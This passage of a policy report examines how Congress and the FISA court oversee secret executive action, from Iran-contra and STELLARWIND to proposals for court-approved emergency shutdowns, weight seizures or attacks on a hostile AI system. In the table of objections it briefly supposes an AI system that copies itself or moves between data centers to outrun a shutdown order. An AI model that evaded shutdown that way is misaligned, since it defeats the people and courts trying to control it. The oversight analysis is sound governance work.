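Legislators can respond most quickly by objecting in private. According to the CIA's *The Agency and the Hill*, a history of the agency's dealings with Congress up to 2004, most administrations back off if a committee still opposes a plan after discussing it with them, though this has not happened often. A president who ignores the committees risks taking the blame alone if the operation fails or leaks, and needs their support to fund it if it runs for more than a year.

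Some legislators have found private objections effective. Peter Hoekstra, a senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, said in 2009 that he had complained to President Bush at least once and got a policy changed. He called it "nuts" for briefed members to claim they could do nothing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*.

Legislators can also cut off funding, though this is slow. Congress pays into a contingency reserve every year, and the CIA can use it to start a covert action without asking Congress again. The committees can refuse to refill the reserve or remove the operation from the next budget.

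Congress can take years to cut off a secret operation, as it did in Nicaragua. In December 1981 President Ronald Reagan approved training for the contras, rebels fighting the country's left-wing government. A year later Congress barred the use of funds to overthrow that government, after the House voted 411 to 0 for the restriction. It capped the money for 1984 at $24 million, and in October 1984, when the operation had run for almost three years, it banned support for the rebels. White House staff then secretly found other donors for the contras, and officials denied it when the committees asked.

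The committees can demand documents and briefings, but they sometimes have to fight for them. President Jimmy Carter's administration refused to update them on a 1979 covert action in Nicaragua, citing a "presidential embargo". An angry letter from the House committee's chairman got the embargo lifted. In 1984 a Senate committee staff member traveled to Pakistan, over strenuous objections from CIA officers, to check whether American weapons were reaching Afghan fighters.

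A legislator who loses the argument in private can propose a law. In 1986 House Intelligence Committee chairman Lee Hamilton tried to bar aid to Angolan rebels until Congress had debated it publicly. The House voted him down, 229 to 186. According to the CIA history, amendments to restrict a covert action have almost never passed without the intelligence committee's support, because the committee controls the information other members need to judge them.

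Finally, a legislator can make the secret public. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say on the floor of Congress, although their colleagues can still punish them. The Senate's rules also let its intelligence committee vote to release classified information; if the president objects, the full Senate decides. But disclosure warns the target and may put people in danger, so it is a poor remedy for a legislator who wants to change an operation without wrecking it.

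Legislators sometimes use these powers to push the executive to do more. In the 1980s, Representative Charles Wilson pushed through an extra $40 million for the Afghan program, mostly for an antiaircraft gun that the CIA had argued the fighters did not need. A FISA judge can narrow or refuse a surveillance request but has no comparable way to demand a bigger operation.

### What secrecy prevents them from doing

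A president can limit notice of a covert action to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight, who then have little help in judging what they hear. Jane Harman, then the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained to President Bush in 2006 that they could not "take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. They have to respond from memory to a briefing that an official with a team of lawyers may have spent weeks preparing.

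These rules also weaken Congress's power over funding. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the eight leaders could urge their committees to stop funding an operation. But they would first have to tell the committees that it existed. The senators who wrote the Gang of Eight rule in 1980 expected the eight to decide when to inform the other members, under procedures the committees would adopt. The committees' published rules don't appear to include any such procedures.

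In 2009 the House Intelligence Committee tried to end the president's power to decide who receives a briefing. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress settled for the written reasons and 180-day review now in the covert action statute.

Members may also fail to understand what an official tells them. In April 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA was behind the mining of Nicaraguan harbors. Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had supported the contra program and was furious that he hadn't known. William Casey, the CIA's director, replied that he had mentioned the mining twice in committee hearings. Most members thought an act so close to war needed much more than a mention, and Casey eventually apologized. The government's duty of candor to a judge is meant to prevent such disputes, though the FBI's applications to monitor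 Carter Page show that it doesn't always succeed.

Presidents have a reason to limit briefings, since legislators may leak. In 1995 House Speaker Newt Gingrich added $18 million for a covert program against Iran to a classified part of a budget bill. The press reported this within weeks, before the president had signed the bill, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund to resist the program. Executive officials also leak, so this is an argument for telling fewer people in the executive branch as well as in Congress.

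### Objections that changed a plan

According to an ABC News report described in The Christian Science Monitor's *CIA planned to topple Surinam leader, ABC says* (1983), the CIA planned early in Reagan's presidency to organize rebels to overthrow Desi Bouterse, the military leader of Suriname, who was growing close to Cuba. ABC said Reagan supported the plan at first but dropped it after strong opposition in Congress. The White House would not comment. If ABC was right, legislators learned of the plan in time to stop it, but the public cannot check ABC's sources.

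A dispute over Panama is better documented. In 1988 Reagan signed a finding that directed the CIA to work to remove Manuel Noriega, the country's ruler, by force if necessary. The finding ruled out helping anyone assassinate him but acknowledged that he might die. The Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the finding after Reagan signed it, but apparently before the CIA had done much to carry it out, and voted 13 to 1 to ask him to withdraw it. The administration promised to warn Noriega if the groups it was working with planned to kill him, and spent more on nonlethal help for his opponents.

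In 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the committee that the promise no longer applied, and the committee said it had never meant to require a warning. That October, Panamanian officers tried to overthrow Noriega and failed. When members of Congress criticized the administration for not helping them, Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, blamed the Senate committee's objections and its cuts to the program. The committee's chairman, David Boren, replied that it had given the administration all the money and authority it had asked for. The committee clearly influenced what the government did in Panama. Whether that influence was for the better depends on how one weighs the risk of an assassination against the chance of removing Noriega sooner.

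The Iraqi case is less clear. Time magazine reported in October 2004 that the Bush administration had proposed secret CIA help for candidates it favored in Iraq's coming election. By Time's account, Congress heard about the plan while it was still a proposal. Members of both parties questioned it, and Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, argued about it with Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser. An official hinted to Time that the administration had then scaled the plan back. But the journalist Seymour Hersh reported in The New Yorker in July 2005 that the government had gone ahead, using retired CIA officers and money that Congress had not provided. If he was right, the objections stopped only the official version of the plan. The White House said that Bush had decided not to help individual candidates covertly.

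All three objections came while the plans could still be changed. The operations needed weeks or months of preparation, which gave the committees time to meet and write letters.

### Two presidents who waited

In January 1980 CIA officers posing as a film crew got six American embassy workers out of Iran. In April the military tried to rescue the hostages still held there, and the mission ended in a fatal crash in the desert. The Carter administration told the intelligence committees about both operations only after they were over, because a leak could have killed the people involved. Most members said they understood why. Birch Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, suggested that in future a president should tell at least a smaller group of members, and Congress created the Gang of Eight option later that year.

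Reagan's arms sales to Iran were much harder to defend. In August 1985 he let Israel sell American antitank missiles to Iran, hoping to free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. In November the CIA helped deliver antiaircraft missiles without a presidential finding. On 5 December Reagan signed a finding that retroactively approved the delivery and ordered the agency not to tell the committees. A second finding, on 17 January 1986, covered future sales and repeated the order.

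Reagan briefed congressional leaders on 12 November 1986, nine days after a Lebanese newspaper exposed the arms sales to Iran and about fifteen months after the sales began. Investigators soon learned that White House staff had used some of the profits to supply the contras when Congress had forbidden such aid.

According to the CIA history, Reagan did not tell the committees partly because he feared they would object. This suggests that notice has some effect, since a president has no reason to avoid telling people whose opinion makes no difference. But he could avoid the objection by not giving notice, and the same fear could tempt a government to avoid a court.

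Congress tried to close this gap in 1991, but lawmakers and the White House never agreed on how long a president could delay notice. The legislators negotiating the final bill said notice "in a timely fashion" meant within a few days. President George H. W. Bush wrote that he expected to meet that standard but claimed a constitutional power to take longer. Robert Gates, his nominee to run the CIA, said he would consider resigning if a delay lasted more than a few days. FISA's emergency rule, by contrast, sets a firm deadline of seven days.

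### A program that avoided the court, 2001 to 2004

President George W. Bush authorized the STELLARWIND program on 4 October 2001. It collected the content of some international calls and emails, and records of who was contacting whom by phone and online, including records on huge numbers of Americans. Goitein (2026) calls the collection of Americans' communications with suspected foreign terrorists a clear violation of FISA, because after the September 11 attacks Congress had made court orders easier to get but still required them. The administration argued that the president's wartime powers, and Congress's authorization of force against those responsible for the attacks, allowed the collection.

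The administration first briefed legislators on 25 October. It told only the senior member of each party on each of the two intelligence committees, a group known as the Gang of Four. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* explains that this arrangement has no basis in statute, whereas notice to the Gang of Eight does, but only for covert action. Dennis Blair, later the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the surveillance program was not covert action and that officials should therefore have notified the full committees, according to the Federation.

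The court's presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, learned of the program in January 2002, and his successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, in May. The government did not tell the court's other judges until January 2006. Neither presiding judge received an application to approve the program, so neither could refuse one. For more than two years they had much the same role as the briefed legislators.

Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on 17 July 2003 and sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. He wrote that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program because he could not consult staff or counsel. He put a copy in the committee's safe. The program continued, and the public did not learn of the letter until he released it in December 2005.

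Michael Hayden, who directed the NSA, told investigators that no legislator had ever suggested in a briefing that the agency should stop the program. If that is true, Rockefeller's letter suggests that members stayed silent because they did not know enough to argue against the program and could not ask anyone who did.

### The dispute inside the Justice Department

The first effective resistance to the program came from the executive branch's own lawyers. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, had written the early opinions supporting it. In October 2003 Jack Goldsmith took over the office that issues such opinions, and he concluded that parts of the program had no adequate legal basis. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies found that the program had received too little legal review at the start and that its value was unclear, according to a New York Times account reprinted in *IGs'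 Report on President Bush's Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009), from Nancy Pelosi's office.

In March 2004, Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program's renewal. On 10 March the White House called in the Gang of Eight. White House counsel Alberto Gonzales later said that the leaders had agreed the program should continue. Rockefeller, Pelosi and Tom Daschle, then the Senate Democratic leader, strongly disputed his account. Each side could describe the meeting in its own way because the leaders had taken no vote, whereas a judge's ruling would have left a signed order.

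That evening Gonzales and the White House chief of staff went to the hospital room of Ashcroft, who also refused to approve the renewal. Bush renewed the program the next day without the department's approval. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and other officials prepared to resign. Bush then agreed to changes, and within weeks the NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk under his authority alone.

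More than two years of notice to legislators had produced nothing comparable. The lawyers succeeded because they had read the legal opinions and could discuss them with each other, and because Bush could not easily let them all resign at once.

### Moving the program into court, 2004 to 2007

The administration then began taking the program to the FISA court one part at a time. Kollar-Kotelly approved the bulk collection of internet records in July 2004, with limits on what the NSA could collect and search. Donohue writes that fitting parts of the program under FISA took "creative legal interpretations," because Congress had designed the law for surveillance of particular targets.

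Even after the court approved the program, the NSA collected more than the court had allowed, as Judge John Bates later found. But the court's orders set limits that the agency's collection could be checked against. No outside body had set such limits while the program ran on the president's authority.

On 16 December 2005, the New York Times revealed the warrantless interception of calls and emails. The administration spent much of the next year seeking court approval for that part as well. FISA requires probable cause for each "facility" the government monitors. Government lawyers argued that a facility could be a large cable or switch that carried international traffic, so long as terrorists were using it. Under that reading, the NSA could decide for itself which phone numbers and email addresses to pick out.

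Judge Malcolm Howard accepted this theory in January 2007. The government's request to renew the order went to Judge Roger Vinson, who refused it in April. He held that the facilities were the individual phone numbers and email addresses, and that a judge had to find probable cause for each one. He later approved a substitute that let the NSA add some newly discovered foreign numbers and justify them to the court afterwards, but officials complained that they were losing coverage of foreign targets.

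Vinson and Rockefeller both had doubts about a secret program, but only Vinson could withhold a signature the government needed. He also had the application in front of him and a court lawyer to help him analyze it.

Vinson's refusal sent the dispute to Congress. Goitein recounts that officials said changes in technology were forcing them to get individual orders for foreigners abroad whose messages passed through American companies. Congress passed a temporary law in August 2007 and replaced it in July 2008 with the law that created Section 702. Legislators debated both in public, which was a real gain over a few briefings in a secure room. But although a court can stop the executive from stretching a law, Congress can still change the law, and the 2008 statute let the NSA choose its foreign targets without an individual order, which was most of what Vinson had refused to allow.

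### Telephone records

The court's worst mistake in these years, if it was one, was approving too much. On 24 May 2006 it allowed the NSA to collect records of nearly all calls handled by certain American telephone companies. The records listed the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. The statute covered business records "relevant to" an authorized terrorism investigation. The government argued that the whole database was relevant because analysts needed all of it to find the few records that mattered.

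The 2006 order did not explain why the statute allowed this. Judges renewed it about every 90 days, and the court did not publish an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until after Edward Snowden leaked one of the renewals in June 2013. Before the leak, no customer could have known to challenge an order.

The leaked order named a company that had the ACLU as a customer, so the ACLU could challenge the program in an ordinary court. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Congress had never authorized the program, because a search for relevant records could not justify collecting everyone's records. The judges did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution.

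Government lawyers had also argued that Congress accepted the secret reading when it renewed the statute in 2010 and 2011, because the executive had offered to brief members on the program. The appeals court disagreed, since Congress could not have approved an interpretation that so few members knew about and the public could not discuss. A serious danger of telling legislators secrets is that the government can later cite the briefings as a sign of consent, as it did here, even though they gave members no power to stop the program.

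Several FISA court judges defended the program as lawful in opinions after the leak, and in June 2015 one of them declined to follow the New York ruling. But by then the courts were disagreeing in public, and both sides had presented arguments. In 2006 the FISA court had heard only the government's arguments, and for seven years no outsider could point out a weakness in them.

The court supervised the telephone program in ways that the Gang of Four could not have. It limited which numbers analysts could search for, and in 2009, after learning of widespread violations, it began requiring the NSA to get its approval before searching. Later that year, according to Donohue, the government reported that the NSA had emailed search results to 189 analysts, only 53 of whom had the required training. Each renewal gave the judges a chance to demand an explanation, while legislators who had been briefed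 had to find out for themselves whether officials were keeping their promises.

### Questions a judge cannot ask

Legislators can object to a lawful operation because they think it is foolish. The CIA history lists the questions the intelligence committees usually raise about covert action, such as what the country would gain, how much harm disclosure would do and why the government must act in secret. Members feel competent to ask these questions because the answers depend more on political judgment than on technical knowledge.

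A FISA judge must grant any application that meets the statute's requirements, and so has little room to consider whether the action is wise. In the example of the foreign company's data center, a judge with a similar role might ask how the government knows that the AI system is attacking American power stations. A legislator would be more likely to ask whether the company's home country might treat the operation as an act of war.

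In practice, legislators are unlikely to be able to judge whether a secret program is legal, or courts whether it is worth having. Rockefeller knew he could not assess the technology or the law. The judges who approved the telephone program were not supposed to decide whether it was worth having, and the public argument about its value began only after the leak.

### How FISA already combines the two

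Under FISA, Congress learns about the court's important rulings after the judge has decided. Within 45 days, the Attorney General must send the intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers any opinion that includes a significant interpretation of the law, along with the related government filings. The full committees receive these documents, rather than just four or eight members, and the committees' staff lawyers can study them.

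ODNI reports that the Justice Department followed this rule after the court refused to approve a classified FBI surveillance technique in January 2025, so the committees had the classified opinion by mid-March. The public got a redacted copy on 11 July. If the court's disputed March 2026 ruling on FBI searches included a significant interpretation, the committees should have had it by the beginning of May. Some members would then have known what it said when they voted on Section 702 in June, though they could not have quoted it in the debate.

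The judge can stop the surveillance, which the committees cannot do, but the committees can change the statute if they dislike the judge's reading of it. The report to Congress comes after the ruling, so it doesn't delay an urgent case.

Telling legislators may not be enough to bring about change, however. By 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both on the Intelligence Committee, knew how the court had interpreted the business records law. That May, Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned of the government's secret interpretation, but secrecy rules prevented him from describing it. Congress renewed the law that week. It ended the bulk collection only in 2015, two years after the leak.

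Congress went further in 2024 when it gave twelve of its members, or their staff, the right to attend the court's proceedings. In principle they can hear the government's case before the judge rules and raise any concerns privately with the executive. But they cannot overrule the judge, and there is usually no hearing because the court decides most applications on paper.

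## Could a court lawfully approve secret action other than surveillance?

Congress could probably let a court approve secret seizures and short shutdown orders inside the United States. A court would have a much weaker constitutional basis for approving a covert attack abroad. The FISA court's history shows that it would need a new law to approve any of these actions, because it once approved physical searches without clear authority and then had to stop.

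### Physical searches, 1980 to 1994

FISA, as passed in 1978, covered only electronic surveillance. In 1980 the Carter administration's Justice Department began asking FISA court judges to approve secret searches of foreign agents' belongings as well. The court approved three. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Implementation of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (1980-81)* (1981), the judges signed the orders without written opinions, and nobody told the owners. In October 1980 the court's own legal adviser concluded that it had no power to approve such searches.

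In June 1981, the Reagan administration asked the court to approve an FBI search of premises that a foreign power controlled, but attached a memorandum arguing that the court had no authority to approve it. Presiding judge George Hart agreed, and the other judges joined him. He reasoned that Congress had created the court, so it had only the powers Congress gave it. FISA's definition of electronic surveillance covered devices for picking up information, not searches for objects. The committees that wrote the law had also said they would deal with physical searches separately.

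The ruling denied the government's application but did not stop the searches. The government had already told the court that, if the court lacked authority to approve them, the Attorney General would keep doing so without a judge, under power delegated by the president. Hart did not decide whether the president had that power. Senator Birch Bayh had warned in 1980 that, without a statute, a future administration could claim "inherent power" to search Americans' homes.

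Congress acted only after the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow. The Attorney General had approved a search of his home without a warrant. Ames pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on the search, but Donohue writes that the Clinton administration was worried enough about its legality to ask for a change in the law. In October 1994 Congress gave the FISA court power to approve physical searches, with requirements much like those for wiretaps. The Attorney General can still approve searches of property that only foreign powers control, so the search Hart declined to consider might not need a judge's approval even now.

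A court for AI emergencies would therefore need a statute that named each action it could approve. If the statute left one out, the president might claim the power to take that action alone, as he did with searches.

### Why judges may issue warrants after hearing one side

Congress cannot give federal judges whatever task it likes. Article III of the Constitution limits them to "cases" and "controversies", which normally means live disputes between opposing parties. They may not give advisory opinions, which are legal advice that settles no dispute. In 1793 the Supreme Court's justices refused to advise President Washington on the country's treaty obligations during a European war. Judges also generally cannot issue rulings that the executive is free to revise, so a law that let the president overrule the judge in an AI emergency would probably be unconstitutional.

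A search warrant application doesn't look like a case, since only the government appears. Judges may still issue warrants because the Fourth Amendment provides for them and judges have issued them since the country's founding. A warrant also often leads to a dispute that a court can hear later, when a defendant tries to exclude the evidence.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) made such work easier to defend. The case concerned a law under which three judges, at the Attorney General's request, appointed an independent lawyer to investigate senior officials. Rehnquist (1988), writing for the Court, held that this did not violate Article III. He noted that judges had long performed tasks without two opposing sides, such as issuing search warrants and reviewing wiretap applications.

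The FISA Court of Review relied on that case in 2002, when it said in a footnote that there was not "much left" of the argument that FISA's secret, one-sided process violated Article III. The footnote cited Laurence Silberman, who had opposed the law and made that argument to Congress in 1978, and who was one of the three judges deciding the 2002 case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question, and the Court of Review reached its view after a hearing at which only the government's lawyers spoke.

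In the same decision, the Court of Review said the FISA court may have exceeded its power under Article III when it tried to control how the Justice Department divided work between intelligence agents and criminal prosecutors. It reasoned that organizing the department is a job for the executive and Congress. A judge could therefore refuse to let an agency disable an AI system in an emergency, but probably couldn't direct how the agency ran its response.

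The comparison with warrants weakens as the judge's task becomes less like approving a search. FISA judges have already accepted one task of a different kind, the yearly review of Section 702's rules. An order to switch off a machine differs from a warrant in another way. The judge may have detailed facts about one target, but the government wants to stop something rather than learn something.

Congress has some freedom to set the legal standard. Joel (2026), in *A Hybrid Role for the Court in U.S. Person Queries*, describes a bill by Representative Jim Himes under which the FBI would need a FISA court order before reading the results of a search for an American's messages. The judge would ask only whether the results were "reasonably likely" to include foreign intelligence, which is easier to show than probable cause that the American is a foreign agent. Joel also points out that whether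 later review is enough depends partly on how much harm a mistake does before anyone finds it. By that reasoning, prior approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo.

### The proposal for a drone court

Americans have already seriously debated extending the FISA model to action. In September 2011 an American drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen whom the government considered a leader of al-Qaeda's branch there. In February 2013, when the Senate was considering John Brennan's nomination to run the CIA, Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, said it would look at proposals for a court for such strikes, modeled on the FISA court. Senator Angus King also raised the idea. He argued that when officials planned a strike over days or weeks, they had time to show a judge in secret that an American was an enemy combatant. He was uncomfortable with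 an executive that acted as "prosecutor, judge, jury and executioner".

King thought a court for vetting drone strikes would be constitutional only if Congress limited its jurisdiction, according to Hot Air's *Do we need a court to vet drone strikes?* (2013), which reprints part of a newspaper report. He did not want judges to approve every strike. The newspaper report also describes a narrower role, in which the court would decide whether the evidence justified putting a suspect on the target list. Judges would then not have to answer a "frantic call" from the CIA each time a suspect came into view.

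Jeh Johnson, who had left his post as the Pentagon's top lawyer three months earlier, discussed the idea at Fordham Law School in March 2013. In *A "Drone Court": Some Pros and Cons*, Johnson (2013) called himself a skeptic but took the proposal seriously. He thought judges with life tenure would add credibility, independence and rigor, and would set an example for other countries that acquired drones. He also believed some officials would welcome a judge's approval.

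Johnson doubted that the credibility gained from a FISA-style court for strikes would last. The court would work in secret and hear only the government's side, and it would probably approve nearly everything because the government would bring only strong cases. He noted that the New York Times editorial page had promoted such a court while calling the existing FISA court a "rubber stamp". He also expected many judges to resent giving the executive "top cover" for irreversible decisions.

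Johnson's most useful contribution was to ask which questions a judge could actually answer. The government said it would target an American only if four conditions were met:

- the person was a senior al-Qaeda leader planning to kill Americans;
- the person posed an imminent threat;
- capture was not feasible;
- the strike would follow the law of war.

He thought only the first condition could plausibly go to a judge, because it depended on fairly settled facts. Officials had to constantly reassess imminence and the feasibility of capture, and he had seen the feasibility of one capture change several times in a night. Making officials return to court with each change might discourage them from reassessing at all. The fourth condition involved choices about weapons and timing that he would leave to commanders.

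He also objected on constitutional grounds. The president commands the armed forces and, in Johnson's view, cannot give part of that job to a judge or lose it through an act of Congress. The FISA judges' work grew out of ordinary search warrants, but judges have never had a similar role in approving attacks on an enemy.

### Review afterwards, or inside the executive

Stephen Vladeck, then a law professor at American University, made a related constitutional argument in February 2013, and Johnson said he agreed with it. Vladeck preferred to have judges rule after a strike. Under his proposal, Congress would give the victim's family a right to sue, perhaps for token damages, so that a court could decide whether the killing was lawful. The case would have opposing parties and a fixed set of facts, and commanders would not have to wait for a ruling before acting.

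Families cannot easily bring such suits under existing law. In 2014 Judge Rosemary Collyer, who also served on the FISA court, dismissed a suit over the strikes that killed al-Awlaki, his teenage son and another American. Congress had not created a right to sue in such cases, and she declined to create one herself. Her ruling supports Vladeck's view that Congress would have to act. His method also fails if nobody knows that the government was responsible, which might happen in a covert operation.

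In the New York Times in February 2013, Neal Katyal, a former acting Solicitor General, proposed a tribunal inside the executive branch, where government lawyers would argue both sides before a panel of senior national security officials. The president could overrule the panel but would have to explain why to the intelligence committees. Article III would not apply, because the officials would not be federal judges, and they would know more about the subject than most judges. But they would work for the president whose plan they were judging. Katyal's tribunal is therefore closer to notifying legislators after hearing both sides than to prior approval by an independent judge.

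President Obama said in May 2013 that a special court would bring a third branch of government into the process but would also raise serious constitutional issues. Congress never created one.

Several objections from this debate apply to much more than drone strikes:

| Objection | What it concerns | Effect on an AI emergency court |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake is irreversible | Mainly killing | Weaker for a shutdown, which engineers can reverse; stronger for an attack that destroys equipment |
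| Judges should not issue death warrants | Killing | Little, unless cutting off a system could endanger patients or others who rely on it |
| A judge would take over the president's military command | Military force of any kind | Serious for an attack abroad, slight for an order to an American company |
| The judge hears only the government | Any secret action | Weaker if the company has to know about the order and can answer it |
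| The facts change too quickly | Any fast operation | Serious if the system can copy itself or move between data centers |
| The government would need an emergency exception | Any urgent action | Serious, because most cases could fall within the exception |
| Officials may avoid learning a fact that would require court approval | Any rule with such a trigger | Officials might avoid finding out whether an American owns the target |

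Johnson worried that if identifying an American triggered extra legal steps, officers would have less reason to find out who was in a training camp before attacking it.

### Court orders that have already disabled software

The Constitution has not prevented federal judges from approving some secret disruption of computers. In April 2011 the Justice Department obtained a restraining order against the operators of Coreflood, a network of infected computers that criminals used to steal financial information. The order let the government answer signals from infected machines with a command that stopped the malware. In April 2021 the department announced that a court in Texas had let the FBI access hundreds of privately owned email servers and delete tools that hackers had left there. The FBI then tried to notify the owners.

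In both cases the judge heard only the government before acting, and many owners did not know in advance. But the owners were victims who presumably wanted the malware gone, and nobody was likely to claim a right to keep it running. The cases are therefore good evidence that a judge can approve the removal of hostile software, but weak evidence that a judge could approve secretly switching off a company's main product against its will.

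No published proposal appears to apply the FISA model to AI emergencies, so the four comparisons that follow are this report's own analysis. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, comes closest. It proposes a narrow emergency power over AI with written determinations and strict time limits. Orders would lapse if officials missed their deadlines, and the government would carry the burden of proof. The agency could act without a judge's permission, and courts would review its decision afterward. Lawmakers have also mostly given the first decision to officials. Examples are the American AI Kill Switch Act, described by Computer Weekly, and a British amendment that, according to TechRound, would let data center operators challenge a shutdown in the High Court.

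### A secret shutdown order to an American developer

Suppose the AI system breaking into the power stations belongs to an American company, which denies that the system is responsible and refuses to turn it off. The government wants to order a shutdown without alarming the public or telling the attackers what it knows.

For secret action other than surveillance, a temporary restraining order is a much closer comparison than a warrant, because the action is not a search. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side if specific facts clearly show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The order normally expires within 14 days, and the other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice. Article III should cause little trouble because there are two opposing parties from the start, although one is heard later.

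A shutdown order also can't remain secret from the developer, whose engineers would have to carry it out. A court could hear the company's security-cleared lawyer before the order took effect or within a day or two afterwards, much as the FISA court heard Yahoo. The order would then be secret only from the public and the company's customers. Companies already challenge openly announced measures in court. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) reports that on 26 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic, an AI developer, a preliminary injunction in its dispute with the Defense Department over being labeled a supply chain risk.

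Congress would have to write the legal standard, because FISA's would not work. The developer is probably not an agent of a foreign power, and the danger does not depend on whether it is. A judge could instead ask for clear evidence that:

- the named system is causing, or is about to cause, deaths or major physical damage;
- the developer cannot or will not stop it;
- a smaller step, such as cutting the system's internet access, would not be enough.

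The government would need network records tracing the intrusions to the system, and ideally a test showing that the intrusions stopped when engineers restricted it. The judge would also need to know who relied on the system. If a hospital used it to manage patient care, switching it off without warning could itself cause harm. The judge would then have to decide whether a smaller step would work. That is more than FISA requires, but judges regularly weigh such alternatives when they issue injunctions.

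A developer might also argue that the order violated its freedom of speech. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects a language model or its output. An order to stop a system from breaking into power stations would be much easier to defend than one that stopped the company from publishing research, because courts presume that advance bans on publication are unconstitutional.

The Constitution might not require a judge to approve a shutdown in advance. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could seize and destroy spoiled food without a hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. If Congress required a judge's approval, it would do so by choice, as it did for foreign intelligence surveillance in 1978.

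### Seizing model weights

Seizing model weights looks most like what an ordinary warrant authorizes. The Fourth Amendment covers seizures as well as searches and requires a warrant to describe the "things to be seized". A file on a particular server fits that description, although investigators can copy it and leave the original in place.

Existing law might cover part of the Seattle case. If the FBI had probable cause to believe that the engineer was working for a foreign intelligence service and kept stolen weights on a drive at home, it could ask the FISA court to approve a physical search. The U.S. Code's *Physical Searches* lets a judge approve a search of the property, information or material of a foreign power or its agent. The statute defines a search to include copying, seizing or altering what the searchers find. The application would need a "detailed description" of the premises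 or property, according to *Physical Searches Under FISA*. If the drive were in a rented storage unit, the judge could order the landlord to help, and the government would have to pay for it.

That power exists to collect foreign intelligence. It would not let the government take a model's weights from its developer just because the model was dangerous, since the developer is not a foreign agent. An ordinary criminal warrant can authorize the seizure of property that someone has used, or intends to use, to commit a crime, but the crime might be hard to identify if the system acted in ways nobody at the company intended.

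Congress could fill the gap with a standard familiar to judges. The government would have to show probable cause that the files were the weights of a named model, that they were at a stated location, and that the model met a definition of danger written into the law. The last part would be the hardest to show because it depends on technical tests that a judge may not understand. A technical amicus could help the judge understand them.

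The judge would also need to know how many copies existed, because seizing the files on one server achieves little if the company has backups elsewhere or thieves have already posted them online. Taking a copy also does not stop a system that is already running. The company would have a fair chance to recover its property later, because the files would still exist and a court could order the government to return or delete them. A wrongful seizure would therefore be easier to correct than a wrongful strike, though the government would by then have had access to the company's most valuable trade secret.

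### Cutting off a customer's cloud computing

In the third case, the system runs on computers that a customer rents from an American cloud company. Without approaching the customer, the government orders the company to cut off the account and say nothing.

Part of this resembles the FISA court's regular work. The court orders phone and internet companies to help with surveillance and keep it secret, even if the companies have done nothing wrong. Cutting off the customer's account is new, because surveillance leaves the account in use.

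The cloud company's customer, who would have the most to lose, would also be absent. The company would know about the order but might have little reason to fight it, especially if the law protected it from the customer's lawsuits. The customer would see an unexplained outage. If the law let the company blame a technical fault, the customer might never learn that there was an order to challenge. The customer would then have no chance to contest it, and that chance is most of what makes a restraining order acceptable.

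A reasonable law would limit the cutoff to a few days and require the government to notify the customer when it ended, unless a judge agreed to a short delay. The judge could look for probable cause that the account was running the dangerous system and evidence that cutting it off would reduce the harm. The government would need the cloud company's records of which machines the account used and what they were doing. It would also have to show whether the system had copies elsewhere and whether other customers shared those machines.

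Mistaken identity would be a serious danger here. Hackers often work through other people's accounts, so the account that appears to be attacking a power station may belong to a small business whose password they stole. The business could explain this in one phone call if it knew about the order.

### A covert attack on a foreign data center

An attack on the foreign data center is the hardest action to fit within a court's powers. FISA lets a judge approve physical searches only inside the United States. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, so a foreign company's servers abroad would probably have no protection either. If the Fourth Amendment does not apply, the main reason for treating the judge's task as judicial disappears. Johnson's objections about military command also apply in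 full if the armed forces carry out the attack.

The U.S. Code's test for a covert action finding would not help a judge much. No court has a method for deciding whether disabling a data center would serve foreign policy better than another week of diplomacy. A judge could answer narrower questions, such as whether the data center housed the system attacking the power stations, whether the president had signed a valid finding, and whether the plan would violate a federal statute. The first resembles the only question about drone strikes that Johnson thought a court could plausibly decide.

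The government would need to show how it traced the attack, whether the system could move before the operation, and what else the building housed, which might include a regional hospital's records. Much of this evidence would come from intelligence sources that nobody could test in court.

Even if Congress created such a court, the president might be able to avoid it by using a different agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* notes that the Defense Department classes some operations resembling covert action as traditional military activities. Congress wrote in 2018 that secret military operations in cyberspace can also count as traditional military activities. A law that required a judge's approval only for covert action would therefore leave the military free to attack the same data center without that approval.

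Review afterwards would not be easy either. In 1998 the United States destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles, saying it was linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners denied this and sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their case because courts had no authority to judge whether the president had been right to attack. Vladeck's proposal might help an American whose property the government destroyed abroad, but a court would probably also dismiss a suit by the owners of a foreign data center.

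### Rules modeled on covert action

Ashley Deeks, a University of Virginia law professor and former National Security Council lawyer, wants Congress to regulate risky government uses of AI through rules like those for covert action. Deeks (2023), in *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, proposes that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool. The document would:

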